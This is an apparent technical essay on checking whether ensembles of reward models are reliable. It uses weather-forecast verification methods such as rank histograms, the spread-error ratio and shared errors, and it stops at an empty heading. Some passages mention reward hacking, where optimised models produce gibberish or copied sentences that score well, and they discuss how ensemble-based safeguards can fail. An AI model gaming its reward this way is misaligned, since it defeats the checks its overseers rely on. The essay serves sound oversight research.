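A rank histogram checks reliability without calculating any variance. For each case, the truth's rank is one plus the number of members below it, so an ensemble of n members has n + 1 possible ranks. If five members give scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, a true value of 2.15 has rank 4 and a true value of −1.0 has rank 1. The histogram shows how often each rank occurs over many cases.

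If the ensemble is reliable, every rank is equally likely. Bröcker and Kantz prove this by counting. The n members and the truth can appear in (n + 1)! different orders, which are equally probable because of exchangeability. The truth has a given rank in n! of these orders, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The proof assumes that no two values are equal. When the truth ties with a member, as can happen when people score replies from 1 to 5, a common solution is to choose at random among the tied ranks.

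With 600 cases and five members, each rank should contain about 100 cases. For an ensemble of n members, the two outer ranks, where the truth is below or above every member, should together contain 2/(n + 1) of the cases, which is one third here. The invented counts below illustrate the standard interpretations of departures from this pattern.

| Shape | Cases at ranks 1 to 6 | Truth outside all members | Usual interpretation |
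|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 33% | Reliable |
| U | 200, 60, 40, 40, 60, 200 | 67% | Too little spread |
| Dome | 40, 110, 150, 150, 110, 40 | 13% | Too much spread |
| Slope | 250, 140, 90, 60, 40, 20 | 45% | Members too high on average |

Chance also makes the counts uneven. If the 600 cases are independent, each count has a standard deviation of about 9, so a count of 115 at one rank is unremarkable. When there are few cases and many members, merging neighbouring ranks makes the shape easier to judge.

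Related cases are more of a problem, because they can produce a convincing shape even when the forecasts are reliable. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated reliable forecasts in which each value depended partly on the one before. One run of 1,000 cases had such a clear slope that a reader would have diagnosed a bias, but twenty repetitions showed that the slope was due to chance. Real weather can't be rerun, so they repeatedly resampled whole three-month blocks of their record and plotted how much each count varied. Replies to the same prompt are probably related in the same way, which is a reason to resample whole prompts, with all their replies, instead of single replies.

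### A score for accuracy and spread together

Forecasters often summarise an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. It compares the ensemble's predicted probability that the value will be at or below each possible level with what happened (0 below the truth, 1 above it), and adds up the squared differences over all levels. For a single forecast, this is the absolute error. The fair CRPS, which corrects for the number of members, equals the average distance from the members to the truth minus half the average distance between pairs of members. If the true score is −1.0, the fair CRPS of the five reward scores above is 3.1 − 0.1 = 3.0. If they were ten times as far apart around the same mean, it would be 3.1 − 1.0 = 2.1. So when an ensemble is wrong, more disagreement between its members can improve its score. But the CRPS also depends on accuracy,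 so a better score doesn't by itself show that the spread is right.

### Bias and noise can look like missing spread

The ensemble with a ratio of 0.5 had a corrected variance of 0.03 and a squared error of 0.12. This mismatch has at least three possible explanations, of which too little spread is the most obvious.

The members' scores might all be too high, by about 0.3 on average. This bias would add 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared error. Without it, the squared error would be 0.03, equal to the corrected variance. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would then fix the problem, while widening the ensemble would only hide it. A sloping rank histogram would suggest such a bias.

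Bias is harder to notice when its direction varies between inputs. Suppose the members overrate long replies by 0.3 and underrate short ones by 0.3, and the data contain equal numbers of each. The average bias is zero, but the biases still add 0.09 to the mean squared error. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warns that a bias that depends on the situation can produce a U-shaped histogram, which people usually take as a sign of too little spread. Weather centres can correct biases separately for each location. It is less obvious how to group inputs for language models, and a bias that follows no known grouping will remain in the error.

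The other possibility is that the measured truth is itself noisy, as thermometer readings and human ratings are. If the noise is independent of both the members and the real truth, its variance adds to the squared error and has to be subtracted before calculating the ratio. In the example, subtracting a noise variance of 0.05 would raise the ratio from 0.5 to √(0.03/0.07), or 0.65, and a noise variance of 0.09 would account for the whole shortfall. The result depends heavily on the noise estimate, and overestimating the noise can make a narrow ensemble look reliable. Noise in the truth also makes a rank histogram more U-shaped. To allow for this, one can add random noise of the same variance to each member before ranking.

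### Faults that cancel each other

Another fault in an ensemble can look like too little spread. Tests can also give a good result for a bad ensemble. This happened with the ECMWF forecasts of 2002, where too little spread in some regions offset too much in others.

Hamill devised a deliberately bad forecaster to make this point, and Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) worked through a version of it in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Each true value comes from a bell curve with variance 1, whose centre changes from case to case. A master forecaster knows the centre but assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are centred 0.5 too high and another's 0.5 too low, both with the correct variance. The third has the right centre but uses a variance of 1.69. Every student's forecasts are wrong, yet the pooled histogram is almost flat.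 The share of cases below any point on it differs from that of a perfectly flat histogram by at most about a third of a percentage point.

The spread-error rule does little better here. The average predicted variance is (1 + 1 + 1.69)/3 = 1.23, and the average squared error of the centres is (1.25 + 1.25 + 1)/3 = 1.17. For a large ensemble, the ratio of spread to error is therefore √(1.23/1.17) = 1.03.

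Separate histograms for the three students would reveal the problem, because two would slope in opposite directions and the third would be dome-shaped. Bröcker and Kantz show that each rank of a reliable ensemble keeps its probability of 1/(n + 1) for any set of states of the forecasting system, so a reliable ensemble passes the test in every such group. The groups must depend only on information available before the truth was known. If a tester keeps only the replies that human judges rated terrible, the truth will fall below the members too often even when the ensemble is reliable, because the tester has selected the low outcomes.

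A forecaster who always predicts the long-run distribution passes both tests too, much like the predictor that gives every word its overall frequency. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking among calibrated forecasts for the sharpest, meaning those with the least spread. If two ensembles are both reliable, the one with less spread is better.

### A flat histogram from an unreliable ensemble

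Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that an unreliable ensemble can pass these tests even without bias or different groups of forecasters. In their second experiment, they simulated 100,000 forecasts by a 50-member ensemble, using bell curves centred on zero. Over all the cases, each member has a variance of 4.00 and the truth has a variance of 1.00, so the members' standard deviation is twice that of the truth. The covariance is 3.30 between any two members and 1.80 between a member and the truth.

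Written as variances, the spread and the error of a very large ensemble would be

spread: 4.00 − 3.30 = 0.70

squared error: 1.00 + 3.30 − 2 × 1.80 = 0.70

With 50 members, correcting for ensemble size raises both the spread and the error to 0.714, so their ratio is 1. The rank histogram is also flat.

Each member's forecast has a part common to all members, with a variance of 3.30, and an individual part, with a variance of 0.70. The ensemble mean nearly equals the common part, but the best prediction of the truth is only 1.80/3.30, or about 0.55, times the common part. The truth usually falls within 0.13 of that prediction.

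When the ensemble mean is 0, the truth is therefore very close to 0, but the members have a standard deviation of 0.84, so the ensemble is far too uncertain. When the ensemble mean is 3, the truth is about 1.6, and the ensemble is too extreme, with only about one member in twenty that low. Cases near the average fill the middle of the histogram and extreme cases fill its ends, and with these numbers the two effects balance.

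Sorting the cases by ensemble mean reveals this fault, but binning them by spread doesn't, because the members disagree by the same amount on average whether their mean is 0 or 3. Sorting by mean is a sensible extra check for reward models, since best-of-n sampling picks the replies with the highest scores. If a reward ensemble's scores were exaggerated in this way, those replies would be among the ones it overrated most.

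Dirkson and Buehner varied the members' standard deviation from a quarter of the truth's to four times as large, and also varied the correlations. A whole line of these combinations, not just one, produced unreliable ensembles that passed the spread-error test and had flat histograms. A part of the CRPS that is supposed to measure reliability did not detect them either. The results for histograms and the CRPS assume bell curves, but the spread-error result does not.

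Something similar happens in real forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner examined two summer months of five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble, for a level less than a kilometre above the sea. In much of the southeastern United States, the forecast temperatures varied considerably more than the real ones. With the average bias removed, spread still matched error and the histogram was roughly flat. But the ensemble overestimated the probability of very warm conditions, which are among the conditions people most need forecasts for.

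### When a narrow-looking ensemble needs less spread

A failed test can also mislead. Dirkson and Buehner revisit an example from earlier studies in which the members again have a variance of 4.00 and the truth has a variance of 1.00. In this example, the correlation is 0.9 both between two members and between a member and the truth. The table shows the results for a very large ensemble before and after two possible repairs.

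| | Variance of each member | Covariance between members | Covariance with truth | Spread, as a variance | Squared error | Spread-error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 4.00 | 3.60 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Every member halved | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Random noise added to each member | 4.60 | 3.60 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The original ensemble's members already vary too much, although most people would call it underdispersed and try to widen it because its ratio is 0.63 and its histogram is U-shaped. Adding noise with a variance of 0.60 to each member brings the ratio to 1 and flattens the histogram, but it makes the members vary even more and doesn't reduce the error of their mean.

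The problem is that every forecast is twice as far from the average as it should be. Halving each member's distance from the average makes the ensemble fully reliable and cuts the squared error by 90%. It also cuts the variance between members to a quarter, even though the test seemed to show that the variance was too small. If reward models exaggerated the differences between good and bad replies, a team that relied on the ratio alone could likewise widen an ensemble that it should narrow.

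Dirkson and Buehner conclude that a low ratio of spread to error doesn't always mean that an ensemble needs more spread, even without a bias. It needs more if its members vary as much as the truth over all cases, or if they vary less than the truth and are more strongly correlated with each other than with it. In other situations, the correct change can be either an increase or a decrease in spread.

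### Three statistics to check separately

The spread-error test can fail to notice faults because it adds them together. For unbiased estimates of the spread and the error, Dirkson and Buehner show that the expected difference is

corrected spread − squared error = −(difference in means)² + difference in variances − 2 × difference in covariances

Each difference compares the members with the truth. The last difference is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. In the second experiment, the terms are 0, 3.00 and −2 × 1.50, which add up to zero although two of them are large.

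Their remedy is to calculate three statistics separately, each of which should be zero for a reliable ensemble:

- **Mean bias:** the average of the members minus the average of the truth.
- **Variance bias:** the variance of a member over all cases minus the variance of the truth.
- **Predictability bias:** the correlation between two members minus the correlation between a member and the truth.

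For the second experiment these are 0, 3.00 and 0.825 − 0.90 = −0.075, so the excessive variance is obvious. For the ensemble that only looked too narrow, they are 0, 3.00 and 0, which correctly suggests that the members should be shrunk. The statistics would also detect Hamill's bad forecaster, whose members have a variance of about 2.40 over all cases, compared with 2.00 for the truth. If the measured truth is noisy, one has to subtract the noise variance from the variance of the measurements before calculating the variance bias and the correlation with the truth.

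These are averages over all cases, so they don't replace the binned comparison. An ensemble with the same spread on every reply can have the right mean, variance and correlations but not help in choosing which replies to check. Dirkson and Buehner assume that the differences between members and truth stay the same throughout the test period. That may not hold when a reward model is used on new kinds of prompts.

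The predictability bias matters particularly for models fine-tuned from one base. If the members vary as much as the truth but correlate more strongly with each other than with the truth, this suggests that they share errors, and their spread is too small.

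## Why members that share a base can share errors

A simple model shows how shared errors lower an ensemble's spread-error ratio. On any given case, write the error of member i as

error of member i = b + dᵢ

where b is the same for every member and dᵢ is particular to member i. Suppose that both parts average zero over many cases, with variances B and D, and that they are uncorrelated with each other and from member to member.

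The shared part b moves all the members and their mean by the same amount, so it has no effect on their disagreement. The unbiased variance of the members therefore estimates D alone. Averaging n members divides the variance of the individual parts by n but leaves b as it was, which gives the ensemble mean a squared error of B + D/n. The spread-error ratio is then

√[((n + 1)/n × D) / (B + D/n)]

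Suppose B = 0.75 and D = 0.25. With five members, the corrected variance is 6/5 × 0.25 = 0.30 and the squared error of the ensemble mean is 0.75 + 0.25/5 = 0.80, so the ratio of spread to error is √(0.30/0.80), or about 0.61. With unlimited members, the ratio is √(0.25/0.75), or about 0.58. Adding members makes the mean slightly more accurate but doesn't bring the spread any closer to the error.

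Pooling has similar limits in practice. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, trained many LoRA adapters on a shared model to predict brain activity in people watching television and films. On new episodes of the same series, a single adapted model's predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.327. Pooling the best 15 models gave 0.341, and pooling all 261 gave 0.343. Noise in the recordings also limits these figures.

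Spread and shared error can change independently. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked teams of identical copies of a language model for rough numerical estimates. After the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own, they disagreed 93% less, but their shared error on each question changed by only about 1%. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, reduced the shared error instead. Six language models predicted how people in 12 countries had answered survey questions. Zerhoudi estimated the models' average error on each question from seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for the other five. The mean absolute error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, while the disagreement stayed the same because every model received the same correction.

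### Reliable ensembles have shared errors too

Even a reliable ensemble has shared error. Setting the ratio above to 1 gives B = D for any number of members, because all the members miss the same truth. In a reliable ensemble, the members and the truth scatter around a common centre with the same variance s². If the truth happens to lie 0.4 above that centre, every member's error is 0.4 lower than it would otherwise be. The truth's scatter therefore adds a shared part with variance s² to the errors, and each member's own scatter adds an individual part with the same variance.

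The correlation between two members' errors is B/(B + D). In a reliable ensemble B equals D, so the correlation is one half. Correlated errors alone therefore don't indicate that an ensemble is underdispersed, but a correlation above one half does.

| Correlation between two members' errors | Spread-error ratio, five members | Spread-error ratio, unlimited members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
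| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Climate scientists reached the same threshold. Two research groups suggested that the errors of independent models should have a correlation of 0.5, because both models are compared with the same observations. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes an older view, in which independent models scatter around the truth with uncorrelated errors, so the average of enough models would be almost perfect. But one large ensemble of climate models did not appear to converge on the observations as it grew.

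Zerhoudi found that the six models shared 58% of their error variance, but this figure counts the whole error of the six-model average as shared, including what remains of the individual errors after averaging. It therefore corresponds to (B + D/6)/(B + D), which implies a correlation of almost exactly one half between the models' errors. That is about the threshold, so on this measure the models' average spread was about right, although they were often wrong together.

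Fortuna and Bertalanič found a much higher correlation between the errors of two answers from the same model, with a median of 0.906 across 529 questions. At that correlation, the spread of a large team of such answers would be only about a third of its error. Thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Between different models, the correlation was 0.591, which would give a spread of about 0.83 times the error. The teams consisted of repeated answers from one unchanged model, so these results don't show how much members would differ after separate fine-tuning.

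The visible share is another way to express the split between B and D. It is the fraction of an average member's avoidable loss that pooling the members removes, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it for language models. For squared error and an unlimited number of members, it equals D/(B + D), or one minus the correlation, so it is also one half in a reliable ensemble.

### Where the threshold can mislead

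The derivation assumes a noise-free truth. Any noise in the measured truth shifts every member's error by the same amount, which increases B. Suppose a reliable ensemble has B = D = 0.25 and the human ratings have a noise variance of 0.25. The measured correlation is then 0.50/0.75, or 0.67, even though the ensemble has the right spread.

Chance has an even larger effect when testers compare predicted probabilities with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose several forecasters know that an event has a 50% chance, but each reports it with an independent error of 10 percentage points. Their errors relative to the outcome have a correlation of 0.96, because the outcome they share accounts for 0.25 of the total variance of 0.26. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and concludes that asking all three is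 only marginally more informative than asking one. Some of this correlation probably comes from chance in the outcomes. The paper compares the 0.77 with values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if chance had a similar effect on the questions they answered.

Correlation also does not reflect a constant bias, because calculating it subtracts the average error first. The one-half threshold can miss everything that the spread-error test misses, since D − B equals the corrected spread minus the squared error when there is no bias. In Dirkson and Buehner's second experiment, B and D are both 0.70, so the correlation is exactly one half even though the ensemble is unreliable. In their example of an ensemble that looks too narrow but needs less spread, the correlation is 0.71.

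### What fine-tuning leaves in common

A reward model converts a reply into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its final layer calculates the score from that list. If the base model represents a reply with the correct dose of a medicine almost the same way as one with the wrong dose, every new final layer will give the two replies almost the same score, whatever its starting values. Fine-tuning can change the representations, but it does little to separate these replies unless some of the preference data depend on whether the dose is correct.

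Members also share pretraining data and gaps in knowledge. If the pretraining text repeats a false belief about a medicine and no comparison corrects it, all the members may keep it. Pretraining each member from a different seed on the same text would not solve this problem, because it helps only with errors that vary from one pretraining run to another. Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors when reward models from other pretraining runs gave significantly lower scores to the replies that one reward model had ranked highest.

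Members may also extrapolate in the same direction when replies are far from the preference data. Suppose that replies in the data have at most 300 words, and longer ones usually win. Each member learns to add about 0.010 points per word, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between members. For a reply of 1,300 words, the members add about 10 points for the extra 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 1. If human judges see no benefit in the extra length, the error is about 10 points. The spread between members grows with distance from the data, as it should, but it is still only a tenth of the error.

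Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar tendency in all 15 of their models, which overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This tendency explained a median of only 17% of the error that a model's answers to a question had in common. The causes of the rest are unclear, but could include similar training text or the way the questions were constructed.

Some shared errors, such as a constant added to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt, are harmless because they cancel in comparisons. In Zerhoudi's survey predictions, about 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when two countries were compared. Disagreement between ensemble members was better at identifying bad estimates of the difference between two countries than bad estimates for one country. A bad estimate had more disagreement than a good one 87% of the time for differences and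 71% of the time for single countries. An error that favours one reply over another, such as a preference for length, would not cancel.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) gives a clear example of an error that members share because none of them uses the relevant information. In a simulation, a robot pushed a T-shaped block, and three separately trained networks predicted what would happen next from the output of one frozen image encoder. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

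The main problem was that the three networks had not learned to use the way the block responded to pushes. The shared encoder mattered less, since its output did reflect the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore do not expect a more diverse ensemble of such networks to help. Similarly, fine-tuning language models from different bases may not be enough if the same training data and methods lead them all to ignore the same evidence.

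Evidence is mixed on how much a common origin leads language models to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are substantially more likely to make the same mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič, however, could not distinguish models of the same family from other models by their shared errors. Neither comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning models from identical weights.

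### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

Collecting more preference data may not close the gaps that members share. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which more training data doesn't help. Every input is either 0 or 1, and so is J, the result of a hidden coin toss. At input 0, the labels are random and unrelated to J. At input 1, the label equals J. All the training data come from input 0, but the model has to predict the label at input 1. Even a million training examples contain no information about J, so they leave one full bit of uncertainty, which a single label at input 1 would remove.

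Preference data can have the same kind of gap. Suppose the more confident reply in every comparison is also the more accurate one. The labels would then be the same whether the judges wanted confidence or accuracy. More comparisons of this kind can't show which they wanted, but a comparison between a confident falsehood and a hesitant truth could.

A very small proportion of relevant data is not much better than none. In a noisier version of the example, the label at input 1 equals J only 90% of the time. If a fraction η of the n training examples come from input 1, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains as long as n × η is below about 0.8. With 100,000 comparisons, this would apply to a kind of prompt that makes up less than about one in 130,000 of them. Targeted data reduce the uncertainty much faster, with ten labels at input 1 lowering it from 0.368 nats to less than 0.007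 (one bit is 0.693 nats).

### When training removes the disagreement

In the noisier example, about half the members of a good ensemble would predict a 10% chance of label 1 and the other half would predict 90%, one group for each value of J. Their pooled prediction would be 50%, and their disagreement would match the true uncertainty. But a member that doesn't know J minimises its own expected loss by predicting 50%, so successful training leads every member to predict 50%.

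Young proves that disagreement then approaches zero for any number of members, while the uncertainty stays the same. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats.

Training that removes disagreement between members would weaken a safeguard that uses the lowest prediction of any member. With five members drawn at random from the good ensemble, the lowest prediction is 10% in 31 out of 32 draws. After such training, it is always 50%. A calibration test would not detect the change, because the pooled prediction is right in both cases.

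The proof's main assumptions are that the networks can represent the ideal prediction, that no other prediction has an equally low expected loss, and that training approaches the ideal from any seed. It also requires a well-behaved measure of disagreement that is zero when all members agree. The usual measures meet this condition.

These assumptions best fit models that are trained on many related problems, with a new J each time, and tested during training on the kind of question they will later face. For Young, these include models that learn from examples in their prompt, so pretraining a language model may come fairly close to meeting the assumptions, but fine-tuning on a single preference data set does not. If the data set lacks a kind of reply, many ways of scoring that reply can fit the training labels equally well, and the theorem does not imply that members will agree on its score.

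### When disagreement only reflects the starting weights

Young's other theorem covers linear models that have more weights than training examples and labels without noise, so many solutions are equally good. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 0) and label 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at its starting value. For a new input (0, 1), each member predicts its own starting value of w₂. The spread of these predictions therefore equals the standard deviation the developers chose for the starting weights, whether 0.1 or 10, even though the training data are the same.

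The general formula for the variance at a new input x is

α² × ‖Px‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of x in directions that the training inputs do not cover. If the true weights came from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the correct variance would be τ² × ‖Px‖². The spread is therefore wrong by a factor of α/τ, which can be much larger or smaller than 1. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and it matched with a median relative error of 1.9%.

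Reward models have more weights than training comparisons, but they aren't linear, their labels are noisy, and developers often stop training before the model fits every label. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the cases the two theorems describe. Together, the theorems show that training can produce too little or too much disagreement for reasons unrelated to the true uncertainty, but they don't predict how much fine-tuned reward models will disagree.

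In the linear example, members with a shared base would all start with the same w₂. They would then make the same prediction for (0, 1), so the spread there would be zero even if the prediction were badly wrong. Language models fine-tuned from a shared base start with the same weights except in the new scoring layer and any LoRA matrices. Different training data or a different data order can still make the weights that start out the same diverge, so the linear example may overstate the problem. The example also suggests that developers could change the spread by rescaling the scoring layer's starting values, without making the spread a better measure of uncertainty.

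### How far the comparison with weather models goes

The table below shows how the parts of a weather ensemble correspond to those of a shared-base ensemble.

| Weather ensemble | Shared-base ensemble |
|---|---|
| Estimated starting state | Fine-tuning seed and sample of preference data |
| Forecast model | Base model |
| Errors of the forecast model | Errors inherited from the base |
| Several forecast models | Several separately pretrained bases |

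Climate research supports the comparison between a forecast model and a base, because research centres often borrow parts of each other's models. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which sharing even one component, such as the ocean or sea ice, made two models' results measurably more similar. Good models should agree wherever observations settle the matter, but Brands, in *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, found that models with similar atmospheric components often have similar errors too. Pennell and Reichler (2010) warn that counting too many similar models as independent produces unrealistically narrow confidence intervals.

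The comparison between a starting state and a seed is weaker. Forecasters can match their perturbations to the likely error in their estimate of the starting state, but there is no true seed, so nothing determines how much difference a seed should make. The sample of preference data is a better counterpart, because other judges or prompts could have produced different data.

Weather ensembles also rely on the atmosphere to amplify small differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for similar behaviour in neural networks by training two copies that differed only by a small change to the weights. They measured how much the training loss rose along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. For an image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start produced a clearly different network. The same changes had much less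 effect when made 0.5% of the way through training.

Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, so small differences between fine-tuning runs may have little effect. In the image classifier, these differences did not grow exponentially, unlike small errors in a chaotic system, which do at first. The effect of pretraining on stability was less predictable in language models. On two of five tasks, BERT was least stable when fine-tuned from its most heavily pretrained version, and longer pretraining could also make the larger model OLMo less stable on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning therefore has no proven counterpart to chaotic growth. Even when two networks end up far apart by this measure, they may make the same mistakes.

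Lead time has no exact counterpart for language models either. The closest may be a reply's distance from the preference data, since the data constrain members less as that distance grows. If so, a single average ratio could mislead as much as testing the Canadian and US weather ensembles only on days 2 and 3.

Weather forecasters can compare each forecast with what happened soon afterwards, and Dirkson and Buehner note that forecasting centres routinely monitor spread against error. Reward models are usually checked against human judgements, which are slow, expensive and noisy. For the rare harmful replies that matter most to a safeguard, there may be too few judgements to estimate the ratio of spread to error.

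Weather forecasting also has no counterpart to reward hacking, because the atmosphere isn't optimised to exploit forecast errors. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work in which training against a reward model produced gibberish that scored highly. An ensemble with a spread-error ratio near 1 on ordinary replies may therefore have a much lower ratio on the replies that optimisation selects.

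## Running the tests on fine-tuned language models

Weather forecasters compare a predicted temperature with a measured one. Someone testing an ensemble of language models first has to choose which quantity to compare and what to treat as the truth. A poor choice of either can let an ensemble pass the test even though its spread is too narrow.

### Score differences instead of raw scores

Raw scores are a poor choice for testing reward models because each member can add an arbitrary constant to its scores for each prompt. Suppose one member gives two replies scores of 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 0. The first reply's raw scores have a variance of 8, even though both members score it one point higher than the second. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the lowest and median scores of such an ensemble are meaningless unless training removes these constants. Models trained on labels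 for single replies, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this problem.

For reward models, the tester therefore needs to test the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. If a safeguard scores one reply at a time, they can subtract the score of a fixed reference reply, such as one written by the language model before any optimisation.

Comparing the variance of raw scores with the variance of score differences also shows whether the members differ by more than added constants, which cancel in the differences. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports results for ten final layers trained on one frozen base. On each of four benchmark sets, the variance of the raw scores averaged more than 4. The score differences between preferred and rejected replies also varied considerably, so constants could not explain all the disagreement.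 These variances don't show that the spread is large enough, because that would require comparing it with the error.

Spread and error must also be in the same units. If the truth consists of people's choices, the tester can convert each score difference into a predicted probability and test that, but the conversion squeezes large differences together. Leads of 4 and 6 points become 98.2% and 99.8%, so members can disagree widely in the scores that a penalty uses but hardly at all in their probabilities. If the truth consists of ratings, the tester can put the score differences on the rating scale with one multiplier fitted on other prompts. The multiplier should be reported with the result, because it also removes any exaggeration that all members share.

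### What each kind of truth hides

Repeated human judgements are the most direct standard, but they can't reveal errors that the judges share with the models. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier summariser that learned from 60,000 comparisons to copy the opening sentences of articles. Its developers blamed time pressure, which had led labellers to treat copying as a quick sign of accuracy. More labels from equally hurried people would also have rated the copied summaries as good.

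When an oracle model generates the labels, the true probabilities are known. Gleave and Irving made a synthetic data set this way. They trained an oracle on their full set of human comparisons, then used its predictions to generate the labels for training an ensemble on part of the data. However, the oracle's own mistakes count as correct. If the oracle is a fine-tuned language model much like the ensemble members, they can probably predict its labels more easily than they could predict people's, which would make the measured error too small.

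A stronger judge model costs less than human labels and can assess any reply. Eisenstein and colleagues used two. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, and they warned that its errors might be correlated with the members' errors. The other was PaLM 2 Large, which was not trained on those data. It compared each pair of replies eight times in each order, and they used the majority verdict. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2 as the judge, which suggests that the larger reward model had overrated some of the optimised replies.

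A judge related to the ensemble's members can reverse the result of a test because it shares some of their errors. In the previous section's example of five members, the shared error had a variance of 0.75, the individual errors had a variance of 0.25, and the spread-error ratio was 0.61. Suppose the judge makes 60% of every shared error and no other errors. The test then detects only 40% of each shared error, which adds 0.4² × 0.75 = 0.12 to the squared error. The individual errors add 0.05, for a total of 0.17. The spread term is still 0.30, so the ratio rises to √(0.30/0.17) = 1.33, and the ensemble appears to have too much spread when it has far too little. Errors that only the judge makes lower the ratio, because they add to the squared error.

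It is therefore best to choose a judge whose base model and preference data differ from the ensemble's, and to compare its judgments with people's on some of the prompts. Banerjee and colleagues used a reward model built on Llama 3 to judge an ensemble built on Gemma, so the two had different base models but may have shared preference data.

### Subtracting label noise

Suppose five members have an average variance of 0.20, and their mean has a squared error of 0.90 against human ratings. If the ratings have a noise variance of 0.30, subtracting it leaves 0.60 as the ensemble's own squared error. The variance corrected for ensemble size is 6/5 × 0.20 = 0.24, so the ratio of spread to error is √(0.24/0.60) = 0.63. Without subtracting the noise, it would be √(0.24/0.90) = 0.52. The ensemble is too narrow in either case, but widening it to correct for the lower ratio would make it too wide.

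Repeated labels provide the noise estimate. If two people independently rate the same pair of replies, half the average squared gap between their ratings estimates the noise variance of one rating. Here, an average squared gap of 0.60 would give 0.30. One can also avoid a separate noise estimate by multiplying two errors instead of squaring one:

squared error without noise = average of (m − y₁)(m − y₂)

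Here m is the ensemble mean and y₁ and y₂ are the two people's labels. Each bracket contains the ensemble's real error and one person's noise. The two people's noise is independent, so it averages out of the product. But if both follow the same misleading instruction, their shared mistake is counted as part of the truth.

### Why one yes-or-no label is a weak test

Most preference data contain only one choice for each pair of replies, so most of the squared error comes from chance, as it does for yes-or-no forecasts. If the ensemble predicts that 60% of people prefer reply A but people are evenly split, the average squared error is 0.26, of which 0.25 is noise and 0.01 is the ensemble's own error. A tester who believed that people split 60–40 would estimate the noise at 0.24 and the ensemble's error at 0.02, twice its true value.

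Collecting more examples with one label each doesn't solve this, because those labels can't show whether every answer is a coin toss or half are certainly yes and half certainly no. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, show that a second independent label for each example can distinguish the two cases. In their example, a model gives a 50% chance that the bone in an X-ray needs a cast. Two doctors reading the same scans would disagree on half of the ambiguous ones but never on the clear ones.

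Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, use pairs of labels to test whether a model's stated variance is right. Among cases with the same predicted mean and variance,

variance of the true probability = share of cases with two yes labels − (share of yes labels)²

Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 50% and a variance of 0.04 on each of 1,000 comparisons, two people judge each comparison, and people choose reply A half the time. If both people choose A in 290 comparisons, the true variance is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04, as predicted. If both choose A in 400, the true variance is 0.15, and the ensemble's standard deviation should have been 0.39 instead of 0.20. When the mean is calibrated, this test is the same as the binned comparison of spread and error with the label noise removed. A small ensemble still needs the correction for its size.

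Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the predictions so that they can estimate these quantities without dividing the cases into fixed bins. They prove that, with this noise added, the test's uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. They also prove that no method can do much better for these noisy predictions.

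Collecting more labels per pair can greatly reduce the total number of labels needed. Suppose the ensemble is off by 10 percentage points on every pair and people are always evenly split. To estimate the squared error of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.002, a tester needs about 16,900 pairs with two labels each, or 34,000 labels. With ten labels each, about 600 pairs are enough, or 6,000 labels. But 600 pairs cover fewer kinds of prompt, which matters when errors vary a lot between them.

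### Familiar, shifted and optimised replies

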